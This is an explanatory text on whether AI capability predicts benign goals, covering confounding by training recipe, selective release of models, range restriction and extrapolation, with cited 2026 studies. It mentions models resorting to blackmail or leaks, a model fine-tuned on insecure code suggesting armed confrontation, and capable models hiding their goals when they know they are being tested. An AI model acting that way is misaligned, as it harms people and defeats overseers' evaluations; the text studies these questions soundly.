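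The result can also depend on how a model became more capable. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) compares two versions of a model called OLMo-3, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). GPT-4o judged whether each model's responses showed instrumental convergence, the pursuit of aims that help with almost any goal. The larger model showed it more often. But further training meant to improve reasoning, which rewarded answers that a computer could check, reduced the larger model's cases from 27 out of 76 to 17.

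### When the training changes too

AI companies usually change several things at once when they make a better model. Suppose an industry's old training recipe produced mostly weak models and its new one produces mostly strong ones.

| | Benign weak models | Benign strong models |
|---|---|---|
| Old recipe | 20 of 40 (50%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| New recipe | 9 of 10 (90%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Both together | 29 of 50 (58%) | 41 of 50 (82%) |

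Within each recipe, strong models are benign as often as weak ones. But across all 100 models, strong models are benign much more often, and the correlation between strength and benign goals is about 0.26. This correlation arises because the recipe is a confounder, meaning that it affects both strength and goals.

The figures in the last row are still correct. If we know only that one of these models is strong, the chance that it is benign is 82%. But another strong model built with the old recipe would have only a 50% chance of being benign, and we can't predict from the table how models built with a third recipe would turn out.

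One remedy is to compare only models from the same developer. Wang and colleagues could do this for six developers, and the correlation between knowledge and avoiding blackmail or leaks averaged −0.14. It was positive for some developers and negative for others. After they adjusted for knowledge, the developer still made a considerable difference. On a scale from 0 (the developer makes no difference) to 1 (the developer explains everything), the effect was 0.34 for blackmail and leaks and 0.57 for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. These developers may differ in many ways besides their training recipes, so the results don't show which differences matter.

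Other studies also find that a model's origin matters. *Propensity Inference* (2026) gave 23 models random goals from a list of eight and found that the effects were more consistent within a family of models than between families. Twenty-three models from a few families therefore provide less evidence than 23 unrelated ones would. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that highly capable models have more concentrated values than small ones, but attributes this both to their greater ability and to more thorough training in how to behave. It also found that values changed between releases within the same family.

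A better way to separate causes is to start with one model and change only its training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) trained versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 on either secure or insecure computer code, then asked each to complete sentences unrelated to code. In one case, the version trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code suggested finding the people and confronting them with a gun. Both versions began with the same abilities, so the difference seems to come from what they were trained on, although the training might also have affected their abilities.

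To find out how intelligence affects goals, researchers could give models of many sizes the same data and behavioural training, then compare their goals. Even then, a larger model might learn more from the same training, which would be one way for intelligence to affect goals.

### Developers' ratings of their own models

Developers publish reports called system cards when they release new models. In its 2026 system cards, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for its successor, Opus 5.5. This difference does not by itself show that the more capable model had worse goals.

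But such ratings reflect a model's abilities as well as its goals. Suppose two models each have a 1% chance of having a dangerous goal. With such a goal, the older model would have a 1% chance of causing serious harm, while the newer one would have a 10% chance because it is more capable. The overall risk is 0.01% for the older model and 0.1% for the newer one, though their goals are equally likely to be dangerous. Even if the newer model were half as likely to have a dangerous goal, its overall risk would still be five times as high.

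Some system cards contain more direct evidence. According to *AI Revealed Preferences*, the cards for Claude 4, Claude Mythos and Claude Opus 4.6 report preferences that the models showed through their choices. Comparing generations of models, however, would require using the same tests each time. Trhlik and colleagues point out that the Mythos card reports substantial shifts in the model's preferences depending on who asked and how. A small change in the questions could therefore be mistaken for a change in the model.

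A more capable model may also be better at giving the answers its developers hope for. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) observes that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would have little reason to tell us. Improving scores could therefore mean that models are becoming kinder or that they are getting better at passing the test.

### Agents missing from the sample

Outside researchers can usually study only the models that companies release. Suppose a company has built 100 models, with 25 in each of the four combinations of strong or weak and benign or not, so strength and goals are independent. The company releases every benign model, but releases the others only if they are too weak to do much harm. All 25 of the released strong models are then benign, compared with 25 of the 50 weak ones. An outsider would find that intelligence was an excellent sign of good goals,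 but only because the company withheld the 25 strong models that were not benign.

Another company with the same 100 models might release every model that was strong, benign or both, because customers would have some reason to want each of them. Half of the 50 strong models it released would be benign, as would all 25 of the weak ones, so more intelligent models would seem less likely to be benign. Knowing that companies choose which models to release therefore doesn't tell us the direction of the error.

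A narrow range of intelligence can hide a real connection. Suppose the correlation between intelligence and benevolence is 0.5 in a whole population, and that researchers study a group in which intelligence varies only half as much. If the relation is a straight line and the scatter around it is the same everywhere, the correlation in the smaller group is

(0.5 × 0.5) / √(1 − 0.5² + 0.5² × 0.5²) ≈ 0.28.

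Studies of only the best models have this problem. Trhlik and colleagues left out models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters because earlier work suggested that very small models lack coherent preferences. That made sense for their question, but leaving out small models would make it harder to see how preferences change with intelligence. A list like Armstrong's, which includes only brilliant people, has the problem even more severely.

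We also can't assume that a trend will continue beyond the agents we have observed. If 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of models were benign at four successive levels of intelligence, a straight line would predict 100% at the next level and 110% at the one after. The trend would have to change somewhere, and we can't tell from the first four points whether it would level off or turn down. We also can't safely extend the weak correlations found in people to superintelligent machines. Human brains are very similar to each other, and nearly everyone grows up depending on other people, but a machine might not have a brain like ours or depend on others as it develops.

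Extrapolating from weaker models to stronger ones is riskier if intelligence changes what a test measures. A weak model may behave well without knowing that anyone is watching, while a stronger one may behave well because it knows it is being tested and is hiding its goals. Measured behaviour would then follow a smooth trend across models even though the goals behind it had changed completely.

### What a single case can prove

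Sample size matters much less for the claim that intelligence and goals can occur in any combination, since one working paperclip maximizer would prove that its level of intelligence can be combined with its goal. It would not prove that a more intelligent machine could have the same goal, or that a superintelligence could have the goal of counting sand.

Today's models provide weaker evidence than this. The version of DeepSeek that suggested a gun shows that a fairly capable model can produce violent text without anyone asking for it, but not that violence was the model's final goal. o3-mini and Mistral-Large show that capable models can behave very differently, which supports the co-possibility reading only to the extent that their behaviour reflects their goals.

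No correlation can disprove the claim that any combination of intelligence and goals is possible, because rare combinations are still possible. Even finding no examples of a combination is only weak evidence that it is impossible. If none of 40 randomly chosen models has a certain goal, up to about 7% of the population could still have it, at 95% confidence. If none of 1.2 million has it, the limit falls to about 2.5 in a million.

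Checking every existing AI model wouldn't settle whether every combination of intelligence and goals is possible. Perhaps no highly intelligent model has the goal of making paperclips because intelligence rules it out, or perhaps nobody has tried to build one.
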